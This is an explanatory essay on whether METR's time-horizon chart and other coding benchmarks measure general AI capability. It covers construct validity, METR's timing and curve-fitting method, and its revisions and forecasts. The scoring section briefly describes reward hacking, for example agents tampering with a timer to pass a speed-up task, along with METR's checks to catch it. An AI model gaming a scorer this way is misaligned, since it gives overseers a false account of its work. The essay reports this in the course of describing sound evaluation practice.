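# Do coding benchmarks such as METR's time horizons measure general AI capability?

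## What it would mean for a coding score to stand for general capability

METR is a nonprofit that tests how far AI agents can get through a task on their own. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and supplies with tools, such as a command line, so that the model can act over many steps. METR's best-known result is a chart of models' time horizons against their release dates. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that METR predicts the agent will complete with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks are mainly problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons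 of Frontier AI Models*.

Many people quote the chart as a measure of overall AI progress. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a repost of a Sky News story, explains that the chart covers software development, then says a few lines later that by METR's account AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article that The Star republished, reports that investors study the chart for signs that the AI boom will last or fade.

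Official bodies also use METR's figures. The Federal Reserve (2026) tabulated them, from 1.67 hours for a May 2025 model to 11.98 hours for a February 2026 one, in a note that also tracks the cost of computing hardware. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by an expert panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites the seven-month doubling and projects it forward. The same report calls AI capabilities "jagged", meaning very strong in some areas and weak in others. Forecasters go further and use the chart to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning roughly a machine that can do most of what a skilled person can. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, judged that the chart, projected forward, appears to lead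 to AGI by 2028. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* likewise treats the chart's growth rate as a sign that AGI is about three years off.

People disagree about whether a chart of software tasks can measure general capability. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that it tells us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group he quotes, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." METR itself says on its results page that a two-hour time horizon does not mean an AI can do every intellectual task a person could do in two hours. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), limits the claim in its title to abilities that matter for AI research and development. According to Newsroom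 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that update added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, and the models were weaker at tasks that called for judgement than at coding.

Some of this quarrel is about facts. A good deal of it comes from people defending or attacking different claims under the same name.

### Benchmarks, proxies and construct validity

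A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. METR's task collection is one. The other coding benchmark that matters here is SWE-bench, in which a model has to change the code of an open-source Python project to resolve a real bug report or feature request. A program then runs the project's tests on the changed code, and the score is the percentage of reports and requests that the model resolves.

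SWE-bench uses bugs that the projects' maintainers had already fixed before the benchmark existed, so nobody needs the answers. People look at the score because they take it as a proxy for general capability, meaning competence across the range of intellectual work that people do, including work unlike the tasks in the test. No one can measure general capability directly, because the range is too wide, much of the work takes weeks or depends on other people, and there is no agreed list of fields to test.

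Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Someone who designs a test for trainee pilots can later compare the scores with how well the trainees fly. Tests of anxiety or intelligence can't be checked this way, because those qualities can only be observed indirectly. For such tests, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl discussed construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality people take it to measure, in "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955). To assess it, they argued, the tester must say what the quality is supposed to be, work out what else should be true of people who have more of it, and then check whether the scores fit.

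Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, applied the idea to benchmarks for language models. They describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the task is to answer word problems, the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one, and the phenomenon is reasoning in several steps. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, but are more cautious when readers extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

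They also give the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, for which examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on such an exam is a fair guide to how it will do on next year's paper, which will have the same kind of numbers, but a poor guide to how it will do on problems with large, awkward numbers, because language models have trouble with those and the examiners avoid them. The exam itself is fine, but its score becomes unreliable when someone uses it to predict results outside the range from which the examiners drew their questions.

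Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most of the articles defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but researchers dispute nearly half of those definitions. The review stops at 2024, before METR's chart appeared, so it does not cover time horizons, but it does show that gaps between benchmark scores and the claims based on them are common. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, reanalyze METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and treat the usefulness of time horizons as the same question of construct validity.

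Validity applies to the claims people make from a score, so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and bad evidence for another. Whether METR's chart is a valid proxy for general capability therefore depends on which claim the chart is supposed to support.

### The ranking, growth and level claims

At least three different statements go by the name of "valid proxy".

The ranking claim is that an AI with a longer software time horizon is also more capable in general. A company relies on this claim when it picks the model with the best coding score for its legal or marketing department. The claim covers only the order of the models, not how much they differ in general capability.

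The growth claim is that the rate at which software time horizons grow shows how fast general capability grows. It underlies the phrase "twice as good every seven months" and Fox's advice in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that policymakers should watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) also describes the long-run trend as more important than the exact figure for any one model, but it is referring to the rate of improvement on software and research tasks.

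The level claim is that an AI can do other work of about the same length as the software tasks it completes. On this claim, a model that can do eight-hour programming jobs can also do eight-hour jobs in accounting or journalism. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, points out a resulting puzzle. Models could by then do roughly hour-long tasks on METR's chart about half the time, and most emails take less than an hour to write, yet billions of people still wrote emails as part of their working day.

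An invented example shows how much the claims can differ. Suppose model A comes out one January and model B the following January, and someone measures each model's time horizon in two fields, software and contract drafting.

| Field | Model A, first January | Model B, second January | Growth in the year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 hour | 8 hours | 8-fold | 4 months |
| Drafting contracts | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 2-fold | 12 months |

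Model B beats model A in both fields, so the ranking claim holds. The growth claim fails because the software growth rate, applied to contracts, predicts 40 minutes for model B, and it reached only 10. The level claim fails by more, since assuming that model B's 8 hours in software also held for contracts would overstate its result there by a factor of 48, up from 12 a year earlier.

If model B instead reached 40 minutes on contracts, time horizons in both fields would grow eightfold, and the growth claim would hold along with the ranking claim. The level claim would still be wrong by a factor of 12, but because that factor is constant, it amounts to a delay. At one doubling every four months, contract drafting would reach any given time horizon about 14 months after software. That may be a small correction for a forecaster who wants to know whether some ability will arrive this decade, but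 it would be a very large one for an employer deciding what to hand over to an AI this week.

The level claim is the strongest of the three. If each model's time horizon were the same in every field, the models' ranking and speed of improvement would also be the same in every field. But models could rank the same and improve at the same speed in every field while having different time horizons in each. Evidence for the ranking claim is the easiest to find, but it gives little support to the other two.

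The claims also require different kinds of scale. Ranking models requires only scores that put them in order, such as percentages on SWE-bench. Comparing speeds requires a scale on which equal steps mean something comparable. Percentages work badly for this, because a model that has gone from 40% to 80% cannot double its score again. The level claim requires a unit that carries over from one field to another. METR's candidate for that unit is human time, which is the main reason its chart lends itself to claims about other work in a way that a percentage does not.

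### Which evidence bears on which claim

The natural way to test the ranking claim is to score many models on coding and on a range of other work, and see whether the order is the same. Newer models tend to be better than older ones at almost everything, so a comparison that spans several years will produce a strong correlation even if coding skill has no special connection with the rest. Comparing models from the same few months is a stricter test, but even their order on software tasks is uncertain. METR warns in its note on limitations that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

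Testing the growth claim requires measurements from other fields that go back several years. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provides such trends by applying METR's approach outside its own task collection. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives doubling times for cybersecurity tasks that are close to METR's. This agreement is a useful check on METR's measurements, but it provides little evidence about other fields, since METR's collection already includes cybersecurity. The growth claim most needs data from fields where results are hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on several metrics, including an index that combines many benchmarks, but cautioned that there may not have been the same speed-up on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify. It calls for more benchmarks from outside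 programming and mathematics.

Testing the level claim requires absolute results, because even a steady trend can't settle it. These results could be measurements of how long a task an AI can complete in another field, with human time measured in the same way, or records of what AI gets done in actual workplaces. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the second kind of evidence, comparing projections from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. If the level claim is meant to cover every field, a single field with far shorter time horizons is enough to refute it. The milder version, that software is typical of most work, is harder to test because it needs a fair sample of fields, and someone has to decide which fields to include.

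Even within software, estimates of how fast time horizons grow can be more robust than estimates of their level. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the time horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times about as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

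## How METR turns task results into a time horizon

METR times people on a set of tasks, has an AI agent attempt each task several times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time people needed. It then reads the time horizon off the curve. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) described the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of the paper that introduced the measure.

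### The tasks

The original collection had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's set of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These take people from a minute to about 30 hours. Another seven come from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research problems that METR designed to take an expert about eight hours each. The other 66 are single steps of programming work that take between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote these because GPT-2 and GPT-3, the oldest models in the study, fail everything that takes a person more than a minute. Without very short tasks, both would have scored zero, and the trend could not have gone back to 2019.

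In one of the shortest tasks, which takes a person three seconds, the agent has to pick out the shell script from four files called run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. In a task from the middle of the range, which took people 56 minutes, it has to work out from example files how to convert data from one format to another, then write a Python script that does so. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip, without breaking any of the tool's functions. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the shortest job that could reasonably stand alone as paid work takes around an hour. The easiest meaningful step in a real software project takes about ten minutes.

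Each HCAST task consists of written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result. METR aimed for realistic work that someone with a few years' experience could do, rather than the hardest possible tasks. An agent can solve all of them by typing commands and editing text, and most involve no images. The tasks also need much less background knowledge than a typical task within a larger project. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online reference page, the tasks focus on software because it has clear criteria for success and agents can check their own work. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that AI companies don't train models on them.

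### Timing people

For the longer tasks, METR relied on outside professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid them bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than the others. METR's own staff did the very short tasks. The study used more than 800 attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours.

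METR estimates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it, counting only successful attempts. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes. The geometric mean gives less weight to a single very slow person, and it suits a method that measures task length in doublings.

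Failed attempts don't count toward a task's length, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. ErnestScribbler found that taking the failures into account would raise the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had no usable successful attempt for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated the length of those tasks themselves. RE-Bench participants were told to get the best result they could rather than to finish quickly, so METR gave each RE-Bench task a length of eight hours. The pass mark was the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on the task.

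METR's time horizons are based on how long a task would take a capable outsider. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours, and says its figures probably overestimate how long the work would take a professional who does it every day.

### Running and scoring the agents

METR first runs a new model on a small practice set of tasks. Its staff use these runs to choose a scaffold, the program that turns the model into an agent, and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the agent on the main collection, with six independent runs per task (the 2025 paper used about eight). Each run ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it can process.

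A program scores each run. Many tasks are scored as pass or fail. Where the score is a number, such as how much faster a piece of code runs, METR converts it to a pass or fail by setting the pass mark at a level that represents human performance. An agent that gets most of the way to that mark fails, as does one that makes no progress. This matters most on the hardest tasks. The models of early 2025 made some progress on RE-Bench problems, but nearly all of it counted as zero because they were still below human level.

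A scoring program can also pass work that it should fail. Agents sometimes find a way to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent told to speed up some code might tamper with the timer. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to check run records for signs of this. Several people then review the suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary.

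The process usually takes one to two weeks per model, and METR does not get to every model. In mid-2026 its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. METR warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

### The fitted curve

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate. In its blog summary of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR suggested that this is because agents often seem to have the skills for each step but have trouble putting many steps together.

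To turn this pattern into a single number, METR uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting outcomes that can only be yes or no. It works with odds, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A success rate of 80% gives odds of 4, because the agent succeeds four times for every failure, and a success rate of 50% gives odds of 1. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds, and METR's curve makes it fall in a straight line as the task length doubles:

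log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes, and log₂(t) is the number of doublings from one minute to t. The number a is the agent's log-odds on a one-minute task, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR estimates a and b separately for each model.

METR adapts item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students at the same time from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR instead bases each task's difficulty on how long humans take to complete it, so the result is in minutes and hours.

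At the 50% time horizon the odds are 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. So a = b × log₂(t), which gives

50% time horizon = 2^(a/b)

At the 80% time horizon the odds are 4, so a − b × log₂(t) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Solving for t gives

80% time horizon = 2^((a − ln 4)/b)

Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of 240 minutes and b is 0.6. Then a is 0.6 × log₂(240), or about 4.74. Subtracting 1.39 and dividing by 0.6 gives about 5.6, and 2 to the power of 5.6 is about 48. The agent's 80% time horizon is therefore about 48 minutes, a fifth of the 50% figure. The same curve gives its predicted success rate at any other length:

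| Human time | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The ratio between the 50% and 80% time horizons depends only on b. With b at 0.6, the ratio is about five, roughly what Kwa and colleagues found across their models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in their study, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes. An agent with a steeper curve would be more dependable on shorter tasks. If b were 1.2 in the example, the 50% time horizon would still be 240 minutes, but the 80% time horizon would be 108 minutes. That difference would matter to an employer, but a chart of 50% time horizons doesn't show it.

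The same formula gives the example agent a 99% time horizon of a little over one minute. METR does not publish 99% figures. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

METR also gives similar tasks less weight in the fit. For instance, HCAST has a family of crossword tasks that differ mainly in grid size, and an agent that can do one can probably do the next. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of four counts for as much as two unrelated tasks.

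The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, whether from two minutes to four or from eight hours to 16. The data don't fit this perfectly. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in the success rate at about one minute, where the single-step tasks end and HCAST begins. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

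### What a time horizon does not mean

METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at just under five hours, and a podcast interview with David Rein, a METR researcher and coauthor of the paper, opens with the question of what that means (AXRP's *47* (2026)). The hours refer to how long tasks take people, although many people would guess that they refer to how long the model can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An agent could also run all night and have a short time horizon, if it spent the night failing at something a person could do in ten minutes.

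Repeating a task does not make it longer in METR's sense. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems, for example, as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people (or copies of an AI) could each solve one. METR uses "long task" to mean one whose parts depend on each other, such as fixing a complicated system in which each repair reveals another fault.

The 50% also describes tasks of a given length as a group. An agent's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower, so trying again after a failure may not help. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

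The difference is large in practice. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every one of these tasks, it would solve 87.5% of them at least once in three tries. If it instead always solved a third, never solved a third and had an even chance on the rest, three tries would produce a success on only 62.5%, and no number of tries would raise that above two thirds. So a 50% time horizon depends on both how many tasks of that length an agent can do and how reliably it does them. The time a task takes humans is not enough to tell whether the agent will solve it always, sometimes or never.

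### From single models to a trend

To find the trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons on its chart. If the points lie close to this line, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Using 13 models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months. The 80% time horizons were shorter but grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 213 days.

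The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time ran from 171 to 249 days. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the whole calculation 10,000 times on task families, tasks and runs drawn at random from its own data, and measuring how much the result varies. The intervals for single models are much wider than the one for the trend. Tasks that take people the same time vary a lot in how hard they are for AI, so a set that happens to contain easy ones makes every model look better. Such errors shift the whole trend line up or down but change its slope little, so Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any single model's time horizon.

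METR also had people read the records of the runs to find out what had improved. In a sample of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent from late 2023, 12 failed because the agent kept repeating an action that did not work. Of 32 failed runs by o1, a later OpenAI model, only two failed for that reason. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early or submitting an answer without checking it. The tasks o1 failed were harder than those the GPT-4 agent failed. The newer models were also better at using tools, logical reasoning and writing code.

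The paper already contained signs of faster growth. For models from 2024 alone, the doubling time was 104 days. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a filtered version of the benchmark of real bug reports, and got about 70 days. They attributed most of that difference to SWE-bench's human times, which are guesses at how long a task would take an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. The guesses were especially low for the easiest tasks, which made the weaker models' time horizons too short and made later progress look faster than it was.

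The paper calculated that if the overall trend continued, AI would reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

### Version 1.1 and the top of the scale

In January 2026 METR published a new version of its estimates, *Time Horizon 1.1*. It revised 53 tasks, removed 15 and added 73, all from HCAST, which brought the total to 228. Many of the changes dealt with tasks that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

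The table shows some of the old and new 50% time horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original tasks | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

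The new figures mostly lie within the old intervals, so the revision looks minor for any one model. It affected the trend more, because estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at about 196 days, but METR had to use its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to calculate this.

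METR attributed most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and a smaller part to new software for running the tests. It thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. The argument that errors in the tasks don't affect the slope holds only if those errors affect every model equally. A change that hurts weak models and helps strong ones makes the line steeper, even if the models themselves haven't changed.

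These doubling times imply very different rates of growth. A time horizon that doubles every 212 days grows about 3.3-fold in a year. At 131 days it grows about sevenfold, and at 89 days about 17-fold. The choice of period also explains why news reports disagree. Newsroom America describes the original chart as showing a doubling every four months, which is close to version 1.1's figure for models since 2023. The seven-month figure in many other reports is the trend since 2019.

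By early 2026 the best models could solve nearly all the tasks in the collection. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. To find the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and it was running out of them. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she didn't take the number literally. There were far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and more of their human times were guesses. At version 1.1's rate of growth since 2023, time horizons would take nearly 16 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top.

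Cotra still thought the result showed that she had been too cautious. In January, when the record was about five hours, she had predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Opus 4.6 more than doubled that record within weeks.

The 12-hour figure already included a correction. On March 3 METR fixed a mistake in its regularization, a penalty in the fitting procedure that keeps the numbers in the formula from taking extreme values when there is little data. By Metavert's account, the fix lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 14.5 hours. Too strong a penalty would make the time horizon too long for an agent that passes most of the tasks, because it flattens the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. A change in one technical setting could therefore move the best model's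 time horizon by about two and a half hours without any new runs or tasks.

In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. Only five of the tasks were that long, so solving one more raises the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. On the curve in the worked example, going from 50% to 70% success corresponds to a 2.7-fold difference in task length. METR noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The estimate for Mythos Preview is best read as a lower bound, and it doesn't establish how far ahead of Opus 4.6 the model was.

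### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues extended the scale with much longer tasks in METR's update of November 20, 2026. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth in a year.

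A working week is about 40 hours, and Cotra had put the chance of passing that level by the end of the year at one in five. A working month is about 167 hours, which is about two doublings more. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, a model with a one-month time horizon would follow GPT-6 Astra by seven or eight months and arrive in 2027, at least a year before the earliest date in the 2025 paper.

But most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, as Faisal notes. Measuring them would be expensive. If three people each spent 40 hours on a task, it would take 120 hours of paid work, and 21 such tasks would take about as much time as METR's entire 2025 study.

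## The view that success on software tasks indicates broad capability

Many people who know how uncertain the individual figures are still take METR's chart as evidence about AI in general. They reason roughly as follows. A software task that takes a person many hours is hard mostly because it is long, and working through a long task takes skills that other long jobs also need. The models on the chart are general-purpose, so one that has gained those skills can use them elsewhere. Any job can be measured in human time, so the scale isn't tied to software. Since time horizons have grown steadily for years, their growth is a reasonable guide to when AI will be able to do most other work.

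A reader can accept any one of these statements and reject the next, so each needs its own support.

### Skills that other long jobs also need

In the AXRP interview, Rein describes a task that takes machine learning engineers about eight hours. The agent receives a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words, have been scrambled. The model produces nonsense because it looks up the wrong list for every word. The agent has to work out how the embeddings were scrambled and repair them. It can't try every order, because even ten lists can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways.

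The table lists the steps in one plausible way of doing this job. It pairs each step with one from finding out why a charity's accounts don't balance, a job that involves no code.

| Repairing the network | General skill | Repairing the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between retraining the network and searching for statistical traces of the original order | Planning | Choose between checking every receipt and starting with the month where the totals go wrong |
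| Record which lists are back in place and which methods have failed | Keeping track of the state of the work | Record which accounts already balance |
| See that the output has improved although many lists are still in the wrong place | Noticing errors | See that two mistakes cancel out in the yearly total |
| Undo the last change and try another method | Recovering from errors | Reverse a wrong correction and look elsewhere |
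| Test the network on new text before handing it in | Checking the result | Compare the final balance with the bank statement |

The network repair also takes special knowledge, such as a feel for how neural networks behave. But people who hold this view doubt that models fail for lack of knowledge. Rein points out that models can solve mathematical olympiad problems that very few people can, yet often fail at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR therefore tries to keep expertise out of the measurement by timing people who already have it. Rein's interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation take about the same time for people who know how, so METR's method would treat them as equally hard, although far fewer people can do the second. Rein replied that this is roughly the intention, and that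 factoring out expertise may bring the measure closer to "something like agency more broadly", though he did not want to overclaim.

Not every task in the collection fits that description. In one, the agent has to find two inputs for which a modified version of an old cryptographic algorithm gives the same output. Rein says this task depends more on expertise than on long sequences of actions, because the solver has to know which published attacks might work.

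METR's review of failed runs gives the argument some support. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* classifies 61 of the 63 failures as poor planning or choice of tools, faulty reasoning, giving up early, or repeating a failed action. All of these could also happen in other work, such as bookkeeping. But the labels are broad enough to hide gaps in coding knowledge. An agent that misunderstands a programming library will also reason badly about it, and its failure would be labelled "faulty reasoning".

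One simple explanation of why such skills would lengthen a time horizon is that they make mistakes rarer. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, attributes the sudden usefulness of coding agents in late 2025 to a fall in the chance of a mistake at each step. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps will finish a 69-step task about half the time. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles that length to 138 steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explored a model of this kind, with a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. If time horizons mainly measure how rarely an agent makes mistakes, an agent that becomes more reliable at coding would probably also become more reliable at other work, such as accounting.

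But random slips can't be the whole explanation. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed. The figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes humans. So agents often fail because they can't do something specific to the task, which may or may not involve code.

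The shared-skills argument would be much weaker if agents that finish eight-hour programming tasks regularly lost track of what they were doing in equally long tasks without code, even when given all the knowledge they needed.

### One ability behind many scores

The model that repairs a neural network is usually the same one that answers questions about contract law, because companies do not build a separate model for each profession. The newest models also tend to lead in many fields. Similarly, psychologists have long noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a common explanation is a general ability that all the tests draw on.

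Models that do better on METR's software tasks also tend to do better on MMLU, a test of knowledge in subjects from history to genetics and international law. According to Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4% on MMLU, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, when guessing would give 25%. METR's chart puts these models in the same order, from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about four minutes for GPT-4, although few of its tasks resemble a history exam. Three models released years apart prove very little, but the argument relies on the same pattern appearing across many tests, enough that Epoch AI combines them into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). *METR Time Horizons* used the ECI to check whether the recent speed-up in METR's results was peculiar to coding, and found that the index had also begun to rise about twice as fast in early 2024.

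A single ability is the simplest explanation of such patterns. But separate abilities could also rise together because each new model gets more computing power and more training data in many fields.

The ranking claim hardly depends on which explanation is right, because the order will be the same as long as the companies with the best coding models also spend the most on everything else. The growth claim depends on it more. If a company shifts its effort toward code, a single underlying ability should improve the other fields too, while separate abilities could let code improve faster than the rest. Wiblin says companies have made this shift, working harder on coding than on any other single skill. The past few years are therefore a good test of the one-ability explanation, and a harder one than the years between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

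### A scale with no top

MMLU also shows why people wanted a different kind of measure. GPT-4's score left its successors little room to improve, and errors in the questions usually keep even a perfect model short of 100%. Researchers then write a harder test, whose scores they can't compare with the old ones. Some select questions that current models get wrong. In its paper, METR gives Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, as an example, and notes that this selection makes models look weaker relative to people than they are.

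Human time has no maximum as a measure of task difficulty. Rein says researchers could place the simple language problems of the 2010s, which take people a few seconds, on the same scale as engineering work that takes hours. Ord calls human time a "common currency" for very different kinds of tasks. When METR's tasks became too easy for the best models, Kinniment and colleagues could add longer ones and keep measuring in the same unit.

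The time a task takes people can also be measured in other fields, as any claim about an AI's general level of capability requires. But two tasks that each take a person a week, such as writing a program and planning a conference, may not be equally hard for an AI.

### A trend that outlasted its training methods

Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told The New York Times, "We definitely weren't expecting it to be such a clear trend." Rein had been even more doubtful. He had expected no regular pattern in ability over time, because progress would depend on arbitrary decisions inside AI companies and on which of them got enough chips.

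The order in which METR made the chart counts in its favor. Rein recalls that a colleague drew the first version in December 2024 using only that year's models, and that METR then added older ones to see whether the line extended backward. In a related check in the paper, which leaves out the very short tasks and uses only models from 2023 to 2025, time horizons grow about 20% faster than on the full trend since 2019. METR considers the two growth rates consistent.

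During those years companies changed how they made their models. GPT-2 did little more than continue a piece of text. By 2025 the leading models reasoned at length before acting, and companies trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The defenders argue that if time horizons had depended on one technique that happened to suit code, growth should have stalled when that technique stopped producing gains. Instead, growth continued and then sped up. Ord takes the clear trend as a sign that METR "is measuring something real".

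Rein himself suggests that the line may mostly reflect spending on AI training, which may also have grown exponentially. He compares it to the trends economists study, which can be smooth because they add up the decisions of many competing firms. If so, the line would still be useful for forecasting as long as spending keeps growing, but its smoothness would not be evidence of a single underlying ability.

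Some predictions that the trend would soon flatten have been wrong so far. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania, challenged the exponential reading in a preprint dated February 5. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, they argued that the data fit an S-curve, which rises fast and then flattens, and that the flattening was near. The think tank replied that OpenAI and Anthropic released models the same day that were still on the exponential trend. Those releases can't rule out an S-curve, because an S-curve looks like an exponential until it starts to bend. Better evidence came in November, when METR still found exponential growth on tasks that a program can check.

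### What forecasters and commentators take from the chart

The most ambitious use of the chart is to predict when AGI will arrive. In *The most important graph in AI*, Todd observes that most valuable work does not come in well-defined, hour-long pieces. People have to figure out what needs doing, coordinate with colleagues and carry projects through for weeks. He argues that an AI with a time horizon of several weeks could do such work as a "digital worker", that managers could hire hundreds of them at once, and that even a PhD thesis can be split into chunks of a few weeks or months. Writing in March 2025, he advised doubters "don't bet against straight lines on a graph" and expected models to handle half of multi-week tasks by late 2028.

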